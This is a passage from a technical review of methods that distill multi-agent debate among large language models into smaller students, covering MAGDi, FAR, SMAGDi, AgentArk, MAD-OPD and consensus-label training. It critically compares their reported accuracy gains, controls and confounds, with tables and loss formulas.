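| + wrong answers | 72.10 | 70.65 | 71.92 | 50.69 | 11.98 | 55.47 |
| + graph (full MAGDi) | 74.24 | 72.56 | 72.61 | 52.27 | 12.76 | 56.88 |

Of the total gain of 10.7 points, 6.1 came from training on GPT-4 alone. Using all three teachers' first answers raised the average by another 1.5 points. The teachers wrote these answers before any discussion, so discussion cannot explain that gain, but quantity might, because three teachers supply up to three first answers per question. Three independent answers from GPT-4 would have been a fairer comparison. (In the FAIR experiments of Li and colleagues, extra teachers did not help until peer review removed some of their rationales.)

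The increase from 53.77% to 54.81% comes closest to measuring the effect of discussion, since it followed the addition of right answers from later rounds. But this also added a lot of text. On the four tasks that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, the graphs contain 14,682 responses with right answers. At most about 9,940 of these can date from before discussion, because when three models disagree, no more than two can be right. Later rounds therefore enlarged the training set by at least 47%. The student also trained for longer on the larger set, since it went through its training set ten times in both cases.

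The results for single tasks are consistent with the gains coming from more training data. The step raised scores by 1.95 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.59 on GSM8K, where later rounds added at least 69% and 59% more right answers. It raised them by only 0.28 points on ARC and 0.44 on StrategyQA, where later rounds added at least 38% and 28% more. (StrategyQA has 229 test questions, so 0.44 points is a single question.) However, the tasks with the most added text also had the most discussion, so better rationales from discussion would produce much the same pattern. Chen and colleagues did not train a student on equally many right answers written independently by the same three models, a control that would separate the two explanations.

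The last two steps, which add wrong answers and the graph, raise the score by 2.1 points without any new right answers. Discussion accounts for only part of the 0.7 points from wrong answers, because many of those answers were also written before the discussion began. The 1.4 points from the graph are harder to interpret, because half of the graphs have no edges, and for these the third loss is an ordinary right-or-wrong classifier. Training the same network with all edges removed would show how much of the gain comes from classification and how much from the record of which model read what.

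Chen and colleagues also tested a graph in which every node is connected to every other. The student's average fell to 54.7%, which they take as evidence that the real structure of the discussion matters. But this graph could hardly have worked, because when every node has the same neighbours, itself included, the averaging gives all the responses in a discussion the same representation. The network then cannot distinguish right responses from wrong ones, whether or not the real structure is useful.

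The full method may have had another advantage because Chen and colleagues set its weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each dataset, while plain training has no such weights to adjust.

The MAGDi student also gained more from voting. When the students answered each GSM8K question ten times and their most common answer was used, the MAGDi student's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 67.4%, while that of the student trained on GPT-4 alone rose from 47.4% to 58.6%. Varied training text seems to make a student's mistakes more varied, so that a vote can outweigh them. There was no voting test for a student trained on three teachers without discussion, so the variety may come from having three teachers rather than from their discussion.

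### MAGDi on new debates

Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) ran MAGDi's official code on their own debates in *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, and it did much worse. Their teachers were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the student was again Mistral-7B-Instruct. The tests covered MATH and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The MAGDi student averaged 27.2%, up from 24.0% before training. Students that learned from only one of the teachers averaged 31.8% to 35.2%.

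Plain fine-tuning on right answers from the debates gave 36.0%, so the debate text does not seem to have caused MAGDi's poor result. Zhou, Huang and Liao suspect that MAGDi's three losses work badly together on this data. The weights on those losses may also have needed adjusting for the new tasks, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. The 36.0% is only 0.8 points above the best single teacher, and the debates offered several teachers' answers to learn from.

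### A second look at the same discussions

*Overtaught, Underlearned*, from October 2026, goes back to the original discussions. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the smaller Qwen1.5-4B on four of the five tasks, leaving out MATH. Besides accuracy on new questions, they measured how many of the training questions each student still got wrong, counting only those that at least one teacher had answered correctly:

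| Average over four tasks, % | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: training questions missed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: training questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.93 | 45.80 | 50.31 | 42.94 |
| Plain training on all right answers | 68.67 | 14.89 | 63.03 | 21.51 |
| MAGDi | 69.75 | 14.40 | 63.69 | 20.40 |
| FAR, first stage only | 69.41 | 14.84 | 64.10 | 21.26 |
| FAR | 74.29 | 14.29 | 66.61 | 20.33 |

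In this experiment, MAGDi's two extra losses raised Mistral's accuracy by 1.1 points over plain training, compared with a gain of 2.1 points on the same four tasks in the original experiment. Almost all of the 1.1-point gain came from StrategyQA, where the MAGDi student got nine more of the 229 questions right. The difference on each of the other three tasks was at most 0.3 points. When Zhou and colleagues trained one student on all four tasks and tested it on three others, MAGDi did slightly worse than plain training for both Mistral and Qwen. It also needed more than twice as much computing time.

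The untrained students' scores are a poor baseline. Zhou and colleagues measured 42.8% for untrained Mistral on ARC, while Chen and colleagues had measured 60.3%. The model version or the prompt may have differed. An untrained model probably also loses points by not giving its answer in the expected format, so part of any gain over it may come from learning that format.

### FAR's three stages

Zhou and colleagues argue that discussions repeat some lessons too often while the student fails to learn others. Their method, FAR, has three stages called Fold, Attempt and Revisit.

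Fold thins out similar solutions. It first groups the right answers to a question by how they arose, for example whether the model had been right in the previous round and how many of its peers had been. Within each group, it represents every solution as an average of the student's representations of its words, giving less weight to common words. The similarities between solutions determine how many to keep:

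$$k = \text{round}\Big(\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)\Big)$$

The $p_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of solutions. For two solutions with similarity $s$, they are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If $s$ is 0.9, the expression before rounding is 1.22, so Fold keeps one solution. If $s$ is 0.5, the expression is 1.75, so Fold keeps both. A solution that represents several others gets a proportionally higher learning rate.

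By this measure, 39% of the right answers were repetitive for Mistral and 40% for Qwen. The share was highest on GSM8K, at about half. Students trained on only the remaining solutions did as well as students trained on the full set, which suggests that much of what later rounds add to a training set is repetitive.

The measure compares vocabulary, though, and ignores word order. It would rate a rationale that calls the number 14 "losses" as nearly the same as one that correctly calls it "games left". Suppose B's sound solution and C's flawed one in the 22-game example were similar enough for Fold to keep only one. With two solutions, Fold keeps whichever comes first in the data. If that were C's, the student would learn the 14 losses at twice the normal rate and never see B's equation.

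In the Attempt stage, the student answers each training question on its own. The teachers had given at least one right answer to 3,778 of the 4,000 questions. Although the students had gone through the teachers' solutions five times, Mistral still missed about 14% to 15% of these questions and Qwen about 20% to 22%, depending on the training method. On GSM8K, both missed about 28% after Fold. Having a correct solution in the training set therefore does not guarantee that the student can reproduce its answer.

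For Revisit, a frozen copy of the student writes new lessons. For a question it missed, it receives one teacher's correct solution and its own wrong answer, and explains how to solve the problem. It also writes lessons for some questions it answered correctly, those where Fold had dropped solutions unlike the one it kept. FAR accepts a lesson if the final answer is right and the text passes format and arithmetic checks. The student then trains once on the accepted lessons. There were only 125 to 309 per task, but they raised Mistral's average from 69.41% to 74.29%.

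When Zhou and colleagues replaced the student's lessons with the teachers' original correct solutions, accuracy rose by only 0.46 points, compared with 4.88 for the lessons, so more practice with the teachers' text doesn't explain this gain. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points with lessons on only the missed questions, and by 2.0 with lessons on only the other questions.

It is less clear what the student learned from its lessons. If they had mainly filled gaps in its knowledge, it should have missed noticeably fewer training questions, but Mistral's share of missed questions fell only from 14.84% to 14.29%. On the three tasks outside the training data, each student gained about one point over Fold. The lessons may partly have taught a way of answering that suits these particular tests. Mistral gained most on StrategyQA, where it got 17 more of the 229 questions right.

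The lesson writer sees the correct answer. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, access to the correct answer seriously harmed the training data, but here the lessons helped. This may be because the lesson writer also had a full solution to work from, or because the lessons made up only a small part of the training.

FAR's lead of 5.6 points over plain training is evidence about how to use a discussion. It does not show whether the discussion improved the text, because Zhou and colleagues did not apply FAR to the teachers' first answers alone. If FAR worked equally well on those answers, developers could skip the discussion and keep the gain.

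### SMAGDi: two students in place of one

*SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) divides the student's work between two small models. One breaks a question into simpler questions, and the other answers them and combines the results. The teachers are five copies of Llama-3.1-8B playing a lawyer, a scientist, a mathematician, an ethicist and a historian. Training uses MAGDi's three losses and a fourth that keeps the two student models' internal representations similar.

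With two models of 3 billion parameters each, SMAGDi scored 74.6% on StrategyQA and 66.1% on MMLU, about 88% of the accuracy of the five debaters, which have 40 billion parameters in total. A MAGDi student, a single model of 3 billion parameters, scored 68.3% and 64.0%. Because SMAGDi had twice the parameters and several attempts at parts of each problem, the comparison can't show whether its advantage came from better distillation or from the larger system. Each result also comes from a single run, and Aluru and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not reflect what MAGDi can do, because its developers used a different kind of discussion.

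In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, SMAGDi averaged 56.3% with Mistral and 54.1% with Qwen, both far below plain training. On GSM8K, both students did worse than before any training. Their outputs were also long, with Mistral producing 1,065 tokens per correct answer with SMAGDi, compared with 137 with plain training.

Zhou and colleagues tested an adapted version of SMAGDi, however. In the original, agents debate to produce the training material, whereas here a frozen copy of each student wrote it from the GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard discussions. A weak model may have written poor subquestions, so the result is only weak evidence about the original SMAGDi. It does suggest that FAR's success depends on more than having the student write its own training text.

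### Right answers with unexamined steps

None of these studies measured errors in the intermediate steps of the teachers' discussions or the students' answers. All three of MAGDi's loss functions would treat C's rationale, with its 14 losses, as correct. Aluru and colleagues say their graph loss teaches a model whether individual reasoning steps are correct, but each node in their graphs appears to be an agent's whole response in one round.

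Zhou, Huang and Liao warn that scoring only final answers may count faulty reasoning as a success. Zhou and colleagues say that neither their tests of the student nor their checks on its training material establish that every reasoning step is valid.

The answers that Zhou and colleagues print show that this kind of scoring can miss errors within a solution. In one problem, Cindy has four pets, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. Untrained Qwen gets full credit for the correct total of 28, even though its solution states that Marcia has four pets and its own equations give her six.

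In another problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The correct answer is a profit of $70,000. Mistral answered $40,000 both before and after the Revisit stage, so its score stayed the same. But after Revisit, it first calculated a loss of $10,000, then wrote that a profit cannot be negative and left out the cost of the repairs to get a positive number. Zhou and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate changes in reasoning, so the examples don't show how common such steps are.

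As an easy first test, researchers could take questions from the released discussions where the models initially disagreed, and grade the steps of the correct responses from before and after discussion. This would show whether the text that MAGDi adds from later rounds contains fewer false steps than the initial responses, though it would not account for the effect of simply answering again.

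## Student experiments that compare debate with other ways of using the same teachers

The MAGDi experiments did not separate the effect of discussion from that of extra training text. Two later projects, AgentArk and MAD-OPD, come closer to doing so because they include students that learn from the same teachers without the teachers interacting. A third project lets the student join the debate but has no such control.

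### Debate against independent samples

In AgentArk, Luo and colleagues trained students in three ways on debates among five copies of one model. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on the debaters' rationales. The second adds varied rationales that a strong model selects for each question. The most elaborate uses reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own solutions and a process reward model trained on the debates scores them.

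For each question, the student writes a group of solutions $o_1, \ldots, o_G$. If $R(o_i)$ is the reward model's score for a solution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the solution's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(o_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The debates affect this training only through the scores, so the student never imitates a debater's text.

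Luo and colleagues report that AgentArk improves a single model by 4.8%, which seems to be a relative figure for the reward-model version. With Qwen3-32B as the debating model, that version's relative gain averages 4.8%, or 2.5 percentage points, over five students, four training sets and two tests. About half of the relative gain comes from one student, Gemma-7B, whose GSM8K score rose from 51% to about 63%. When the debaters were copies of Qwen3-8B or Gemma3-27B, the same student gained only 0.6 to 2.3 points.

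The two fine-tuning versions were less consistent than the reward-model version, which raised accuracy in all 40 combinations of student, training set and test with Qwen3-32B as teacher. Plain training on the traces lowered accuracy in 13 of these combinations, and training on diverse traces lowered it in 16. Training on diverse traces still raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, because a few students improved a lot on GSM8K.

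Luo and colleagues also replaced debate with self-consistency, and with AgentVerse, another framework for collaboration among agents. In these tests Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B on GSM8K questions. Before training, the student scored 88.17% on GSM8K and 59.65% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last row below gives the debate results for the same teacher, student and training set:

| Accuracy on GSM8K / MedMCQA, % | Traces | Diverse traces | Reward model |
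|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 88.20 / 59.58 | 88.57 / 59.86 | 88.58 / 59.81 |
| AgentVerse | 88.12 / 59.70 | 88.48 / 59.85 | 88.53 / 59.78 |
| Debate | 86.73 / 60.03 | 87.11 / 59.48 | 89.05 / 60.04 |

With both kinds of fine-tuning, the student scored about 1.5 points lower on GSM8K after learning from debates than from independent samples. With the reward model, it scored 0.5 points higher, a difference of about six of the 1,319 test questions. This lead is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists 88.63% for what looks like the same debate run, which would reduce the lead to 0.05 points.

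AgentArk's most direct test of the exchange between agents found almost no benefit from it. The test was not very sensitive, since the student had little room to improve, and Luo and colleagues do not say how many independent samples they used. Repeating the test with Gemma-7B, which gained 12 points from the debates, would be more informative.

### What else could explain AgentArk's gains

The debate topic made little difference to the reward-model version. Gemma-7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K after training on medical debates and 63.1% after training on GSM8K debates. Luo and colleagues take results like this as a sign that general reasoning behaviour carries over between subjects, but the student may have learned something simpler, such as giving its answer in the expected format.

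The size of the reward model hardly mattered either, although Luo and colleagues write that larger ones bring stronger gains. The smallest student averaged 42.63% on GSM8K whether its reward model had 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the larger reward model added 0.07 points. If students were learning mainly from the reward model's scores for their steps, a more capable reward model should have helped more.

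Students can also get some of the gain without debate. A GSM8K comparison of AgentArk with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own solutions, found gains of 0.99% and 1.62%, apparently in AgentArk's favour. On MedMCQA, training on the correct answers alone, without rationales, beat every version of AgentArk for three of the five students, by 4.5 to 6.3 points when Qwen3-32B was the teacher and MedMCQA the training set. Answer-only training on GSM8K made four of the five students worse at GSM8K, so rationales seem to matter in mathematics.

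When Luo and colleagues raised the number of debaters from five to ten and then twenty, the Qwen3-8B student improved modestly, with smaller gains at each step. The 0.6-billion-parameter student did not benefit and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to its limited capacity to absorb longer and more varied reasoning. They did not test groups smaller than five, so it is unclear whether the smaller student benefited from the first five debaters.

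Gemma-7B gained 12 to 15 points from GSM8K debates among copies of Qwen3-32B, but only 1.9 to 2.7 points on GSM8K when its teachers were five different models, including Qwen3-32B. The comparison is rough because Luo and colleagues do not say which questions or how much text they used for the mixed group.

The amount of training text is uncertain elsewhere too. The paper lists six rationales per question for every dataset and teacher. Five debaters and the agent that summarizes their answers would produce six if the answer filter had removed nothing, so the counts may describe the data before filtering.

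The versions also used different amounts of compute. For an 8-billion-parameter student, plain fine-tuning took about six hours on one GPU. The reward-model version took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly 27 times as much GPU time.

### Ratings of the students' reasoning

Besides accuracy, Luo and colleagues had another language model, InternLM2.5-20B, rate the students' written reasoning on samples of 100 problems:

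| Average rating | Before training | Traces | Diverse traces | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checks intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Finds and corrects errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Is coherent overall | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |

All three students improved on all four measures. According to the text, the reward-model student scored highest on every measure, but the student trained on diverse traces did better at breaking problems into steps and at finding errors. The ratings did not include a student trained on independent samples, so they cannot show whether the debate caused the improvement.

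The ratings also measure how rationales are written, not how many false statements they contain. In one printed example, about a collection of coloured eggs, a distilled student gets the right total of 27, repeats the whole solution, and then says its reasoning is correct. A judge that looks for signs of checking may reward that last sentence, even though the student has checked nothing. The reward-model student's large lead in coherence is harder to explain this way, but a coherent rationale can still rest on a false premise.

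### Teachers that debate and then grade the student's text

In *MAD-OPD*, as in other on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text instead of imitating text written by the teachers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teachers'. If a teacher shares the student's mistake, its probabilities can't correct the student, and the debate is meant to reduce the number of such cases.

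Two teachers first debate the problem for two rounds. Afterwards they go through the student's text with the whole debate in view, while the student sees only the problem. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_k\, D\big(p_k(\cdot \mid x, H, \hat{y}_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the student's text, $H$ is the debate transcript, and $p_k$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that teacher $k$ and the student assign. $D$ measures how far apart these probabilities are, and $w_k$ is a weight based on the teacher's stated confidence. In tasks with several steps, such as booking a trip with software tools, $x$ includes the steps the student has already taken, and the teachers hold a new debate at each step.

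In one published example, a user writing on October 6 asks to plan a trip "next month" from the 16th to the 30th. The 14-billion-parameter teacher correctly counts 14 days but places the trip in October instead of November. The 8-billion-parameter teacher places it in November but counts 15 days. After each teacher receives the other's answer, both answer November and 14 days.

Suppose the student gives October a probability of 90% and November 10%. A teacher with the same probabilities adds nothing to the loss. If the debate moves the teacher to 5% and 95%, $D$ is 0.43 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the developers use for tool tasks, and 2.4 under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they use for code. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69, which keeps a single token from dominating the training. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit,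 but it pushes the student to commit to one way of writing a program when several would work.

### The control with two silent teachers

The developers of *MAD-OPD* also trained students with two teachers that grade the text but do not debate. The most detailed comparison uses the 14- and 8-billion-parameter teachers above and a student with 4 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three tests of tool use and two of coding:

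| Accuracy, % | Tool use | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.65 | 41.50 |
| Stronger teacher alone | 23.26 | 44.41 |
| Two teachers, no debate | 24.14 | 41.97 |
| Two teachers, debate, equal weights | 23.95 | 46.60 |
| Two teachers, debate, confidence weights | 25.69 | 48.12 |

All the students in the last four rows were trained once on the same questions, so a larger training set cannot explain the differences. With equal weights, debate made almost no difference on tool use (−0.2 points) but added 4.6 points on code.

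Part of the gain on code offsets a loss caused by the second teacher. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, that teacher scored 20.9%, below the student's 22.7% before any training. Adding its guidance without a debate lowered the student's coding average by 2.4 points. Debate with equal weights gained 2.2 points over using the stronger teacher alone.

The effect of the confidence weights is hard to explain. In the trip example, the teachers end with confidences of 95 and 90 out of 100, which the formula turns into weights of 51% and 49%. Such a small change from equal weights is unlikely to add 1.7 points on tool use and 1.5 on code. Either the teachers' confidence differs much more in other debates, or chance differences between training runs are large enough to produce these gains. The paper repeats the coding tests 16 times per student, but this measures variation in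 the student's answers, not between training runs.

The full method's advantage appeared in all six combinations of teachers and student that the developers tried. On average, the method beat two teachers that did not debate by 1.8 points on tool use and 3.4 on code, and the stronger teacher alone by 1.9 and 2.4. The developers chose which version of each student to report by its score on two of the five tests, which could inflate the results on those two. On the other three, the average gains over teachers that did not debate were 2.1, 0.9 and 3.4 points, so the choice of version does not explain the advantage.

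On LiveCodeBench, the 4-billion-parameter student also scored higher than its stronger teacher (29.8% against 25.6%). In the other five of the six combinations, the student scored below its stronger teacher, by 13 points in one case. The developers take the one higher score as evidence that debate lifts the limit set by a single teacher.

### Is it the exchange or the worked solutions?

The two silent teachers differ from the debating ones in more than the exchange. They seem to grade the student's text without first solving the problem, whereas the debating teachers can refer to four written solutions, two from each round. Solving a problem first may make a teacher a better grader, even if no other model reads its solution.

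An experiment on the number of rounds does not settle this. With no rounds, the stronger teacher grades alone, and with one round, according to the paper, the method reduces to the two silent teachers. Going from one round to two therefore adds the exchange, and apparently also the worked solutions and the confidence weights. Two rounds gave the best results on every test. A third lowered the tool-use average by 8.27%, which the developers attribute to the longer transcript. If they mean percentage points, as they usually do, the student fell to 17.4%, below its score before training; if they mean a relative drop, it fell to about 23.6%, close to its score with the silent teachers.

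Each teacher could write a solution, revise it alone and then grade the student's text while seeing only its own work, which would isolate the effect of the exchange between teachers. This would also reduce the difference in computing, since the debating teachers write four responses for every step the student takes and the teachers that don't debate apparently write none.

### A student that joins the debate

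In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao have the student, Mistral-7B, debate its three larger teachers for up to four rounds. After each round, every agent with a wrong answer sees the correct one and writes a reflection on its mistake. Agents with right answers write feedback for the others, and all agents read the reflections and feedback before the next round. Because the correct answers shape this text, they may contribute more to an agent's corrections than its peers' arguments do.

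In one debate, the student must find the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, which is 16. The student's stated method is the Euclidean algorithm, but it mostly tries prime factorization, gets the factors wrong and answers 36. A teacher's feedback lists the correct factors, so here the debaters do examine individual steps. The student's own reflection is less accurate. It includes the claim that prime factorization can give incorrect results with larger numbers, but the method is valid and the student only applied it badly.

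The student first trains on the correct responses alone. It then learns from preference trees, each of which joins a correct and an incorrect response from the same round. The root of the tree is the question with the responses, reflections and feedback from the round before, and the two responses are its branches. Let $y_w$ be the correct response, $y_l$ the incorrect one and $c$ the text at the root. The loss for one pair is

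$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If $\beta$ is 1, and training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the incorrect one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

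The preference trees raised the student's average over MATH and the three MMLU-Pro subjects from 36.0% after the first stage to 38.2%. Most of the gain came from physics, where the student got 18 more of 325 questions right. In computer science it got one more right, and on MATH its score fell slightly. Training on the same pairs with another objective gave nearly the same average (38.1%).

This gain is weak evidence for debate, because developers can also pair right and wrong answers that several models wrote independently. Zhou, Huang and Liao did not try this, and they did not train a student on the three teachers' answers without a debate. The amount of data is also a problem, because their 1,000 MATH debates supplied 6,957 correct responses and 7,744 preference pairs, whereas a single teacher that answers each question once would supply at most 1,000 responses.

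They did test the reflections and feedback by leaving them out of the training data. In these tests, each student answered a physics question, criticized its own answer and then revised it:

| Training data | Accuracy on physics after revising, % |
|---|---|
| Everything | 36.92 |
| No self-reflections | 33.85 |
| No teacher feedback | 32.31 |
| Neither | 31.38 |

The written criticism seems to help a student correct itself on a second attempt. Without a second attempt, the full student scored 34.77%, but the paper gives no such score for the other three students, so it is unclear whether the criticism also improved their first answers. First answers matter more for a student meant to respond quickly and with little compute.

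The student may not need to take part in the debate. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the MATH debates in which Mistral had been the student, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 48.0%. Mistral gained far more (from 8.0% to 17.3%), but it started much lower. Training the same student separately on its own debates and on another model's debates would show whether taking part helps.

### The controlled gains side by side

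The table gives the differences that come closest to an effect of the exchange, and what else differed between the two students:

| Comparison | Difference, points | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| AgentArk traces: debate against self-consistency | −1.5 on GSM8K, +0.5 on MedMCQA | Number of samples not given |
| AgentArk reward model: debate against self-consistency | +0.5 on GSM8K, +0.2 on MedMCQA | Number of samples not given |
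| MAD-OPD, equal weights: debate against silent teachers | −0.2 on tool use, +4.6 on code | Worked solutions, compute |
| Debate and Reflect, first stage: debate against best single teacher | +0.8 on average | Number of teachers, use of the answer key, probably amount of text |

Only the result on code is large, and it comes from a method that uses the teachers' probabilities. For developers who can get only text from their teachers, these experiments give little reason to prefer debate to independent samples. The poor results with AgentArk's traces fit Ferreira and colleagues' finding that, for answers, a vote over independent samples did as well as debate.

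Debate may also suit code better than it suits grade-school mathematics. *MAD-OPD* argues that two teachers who don't debate often favour different ways of writing the same program, so their averaged guidance steers the student toward an incoherent mixture. In a debate, the teachers can settle on one version before they grade the student's text. If this is right, much of the benefit comes from coordination between the teachers, and a simpler procedure might provide it. For example, the stronger teacher could write a solution alone, and both teachers could refer to it while grading.

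## Training on debates without an answer key

Most of the methods so far needed an answer key, which new questions often lack. Some developers therefore filter rationales by the consensus label, the answer most debaters end on.

### How a wrong consensus becomes the target

Suppose $n$ agents debate question $x_i$, and agent $j$ ends with rationale $r_{ij}$ and answer $a_{ij}$. The training set is then

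$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, r_{ij}, a_{ij}) : a_{ij} = \tilde{y}_i\}$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$, the consensus label, is the most common of the $n$ answers. When the majority is right, this keeps the same rationales as an answer filter. When the majority is wrong, it keeps the wrong rationales and discards any right ones.

Suppose two agents answer 14 to the 22-game problem and only B gives the correct answer, 15. The majority label is 14, so supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to imitate the two wrong rationales. Methods that learn from pairs of good and bad examples do more damage, because they use B's sound solution as the bad example and make the student less likely to produce it.

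Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Suppose a problem is wrongly labeled 14 when the right answer is 15, and the student writes eight solutions, six ending in 14 and two in 15. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. AgentArk's advantage formula then gives each wrong solution an advantage of about 0.58 and each right one about −1.73. If all eight solutions end in 14, every advantage is zero and the label has no effect. Wrong labels therefore harm this kind of training on problems where the student could still have found the right answer.

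Shared errors are the main danger because, unlike scattered errors, they push the student in one direction. In the earlier example of three agents with a common false belief, more than a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong. Copies of one model tend to agree even more after a debate.

### A team of generators and critics

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a team of six models, all starting as copies of one model, on the team's own debates. Three generators write the first answers, and three critics read a summary of the other agents' answers and respond in round two. The training set for each task had 500 questions without answers.

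Each generator learns from its own first-round responses that match the final consensus. The critics learn from records of both rounds in which the agent ended on the consensus. In some of these records the agent held that answer from the start, and in others it changed to it. An adjustable setting controls the proportion of each kind.

The second group is supposed to teach correction, but if the consensus is wrong, the group can include agents that gave up a right answer. If B abandons the correct answer, 15, for the majority's 14, its record counts as a correction, and a critic trained on that record learns to give in to a wrong majority.

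On problems from the three easiest levels of MATH, the team built from Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. Mistral-7B rose from 22.5% to 28.2% over the same rounds. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on all the debate responses that matched the consensus, accuracy stalled after the first round and then fell. They attribute this to the single model's answers becoming more alike, which did not happen with the team's.

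The paper uses a simple model to explain why the team's members stay different. Each agent has a skill score for each of three topics. Training multiplies each score by one plus that score, then rescales the three scores to sum to one. An agent that starts at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so a small chance lead grows into a specialty. The model shows how agents could become more different, but not why they would improve, because each agent's total skill never changes.

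### What remains without the debate

The 66.0% belongs to six models that debate every test question. A developer who wants one cheap student needs to know how well a trained model does alone. Subramaniam and colleagues tested this after one round of training:

| Accuracy, % | Untrained, alone | Untrained, debating | One trained model, alone | One trained model, debating with itself | Full team |
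|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.60 | 83.30 | 75.00 | 83.60 | 85.60 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 81.20 | 84.40 | 83.60 | 86.80 | 88.60 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 35.60 | 52.60 | 51.20 | 55.00 | 58.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 75.00 | 78.40 | 81.60 | 84.40 | 88.60 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 46.83 | 55.73 | 48.89 | 56.80 | 60.60 |
| Phi-3, MATH | 45.60 | 53.40 | 50.20 | 56.80 | 58.80 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 16.60 | 18.20 | 17.22 | 19.21 | 22.50 |
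| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 46.80 | 51.60 | 48.80 | 52.40 | 57.40 |

After training, Phi-3's score on MATH rose from 45.6% to 50.2% when it answered alone, and to 56.8% when it also debated. The other 6.6 points came from debate, which requires several responses to every question. Debate without training improved all four models' MATH scores more than training without debate did (5.8 points on average, against 2.3). Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gains from training could be due to chance.

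The results on GSM8K vary more. After training, GPT-3.5 did not improve when it answered alone, while Mistral gained 15.6 points. Untrained Mistral gained about as much from debating, so it could probably already solve problems that it missed in a single attempt.

Subramaniam and colleagues also report that their team beats STaR, a method in which a model trains on its own solutions after checking them against an answer key. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again. But the STaR model apparently answers alone, so the fairer comparison is with the single trained model that also does. STaR does better in five of the six cases where the paper gives both figures, so the consensus label did not make up for the lack of an answer key.

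The same tables allow a rough comparison between debate labels and ordinary votes as training data. One baseline trained a model on responses that matched a vote taken without discussion, then used voting at test time. Over the four models and two tests, this training added an average of 2.1 points to the untrained model's voting score. Training a single model on debate data added 2.2 points to the untrained model's debate score. Debate data therefore does not seem to have been better training material, although debate gave better results than voting at test time.

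### Consensus labels with other training methods

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of learning from a consensus. Three copies of a small model debated for two rounds, with at most 256 tokens per response. The final responses that matched the majority became good examples, and the others became bad ones. Each model trained on 1,500 questions per dataset, without an answer key.

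The table gives the accuracy of one model answering alone. Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the majority's responses. With rewards, the model writes new solutions and gets a point for each one that matches the label. With preference pairs, it learns to favour a majority response over a minority one.

| Accuracy, % | Before training | Imitation | Rewards | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
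| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 76.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 46.0 |

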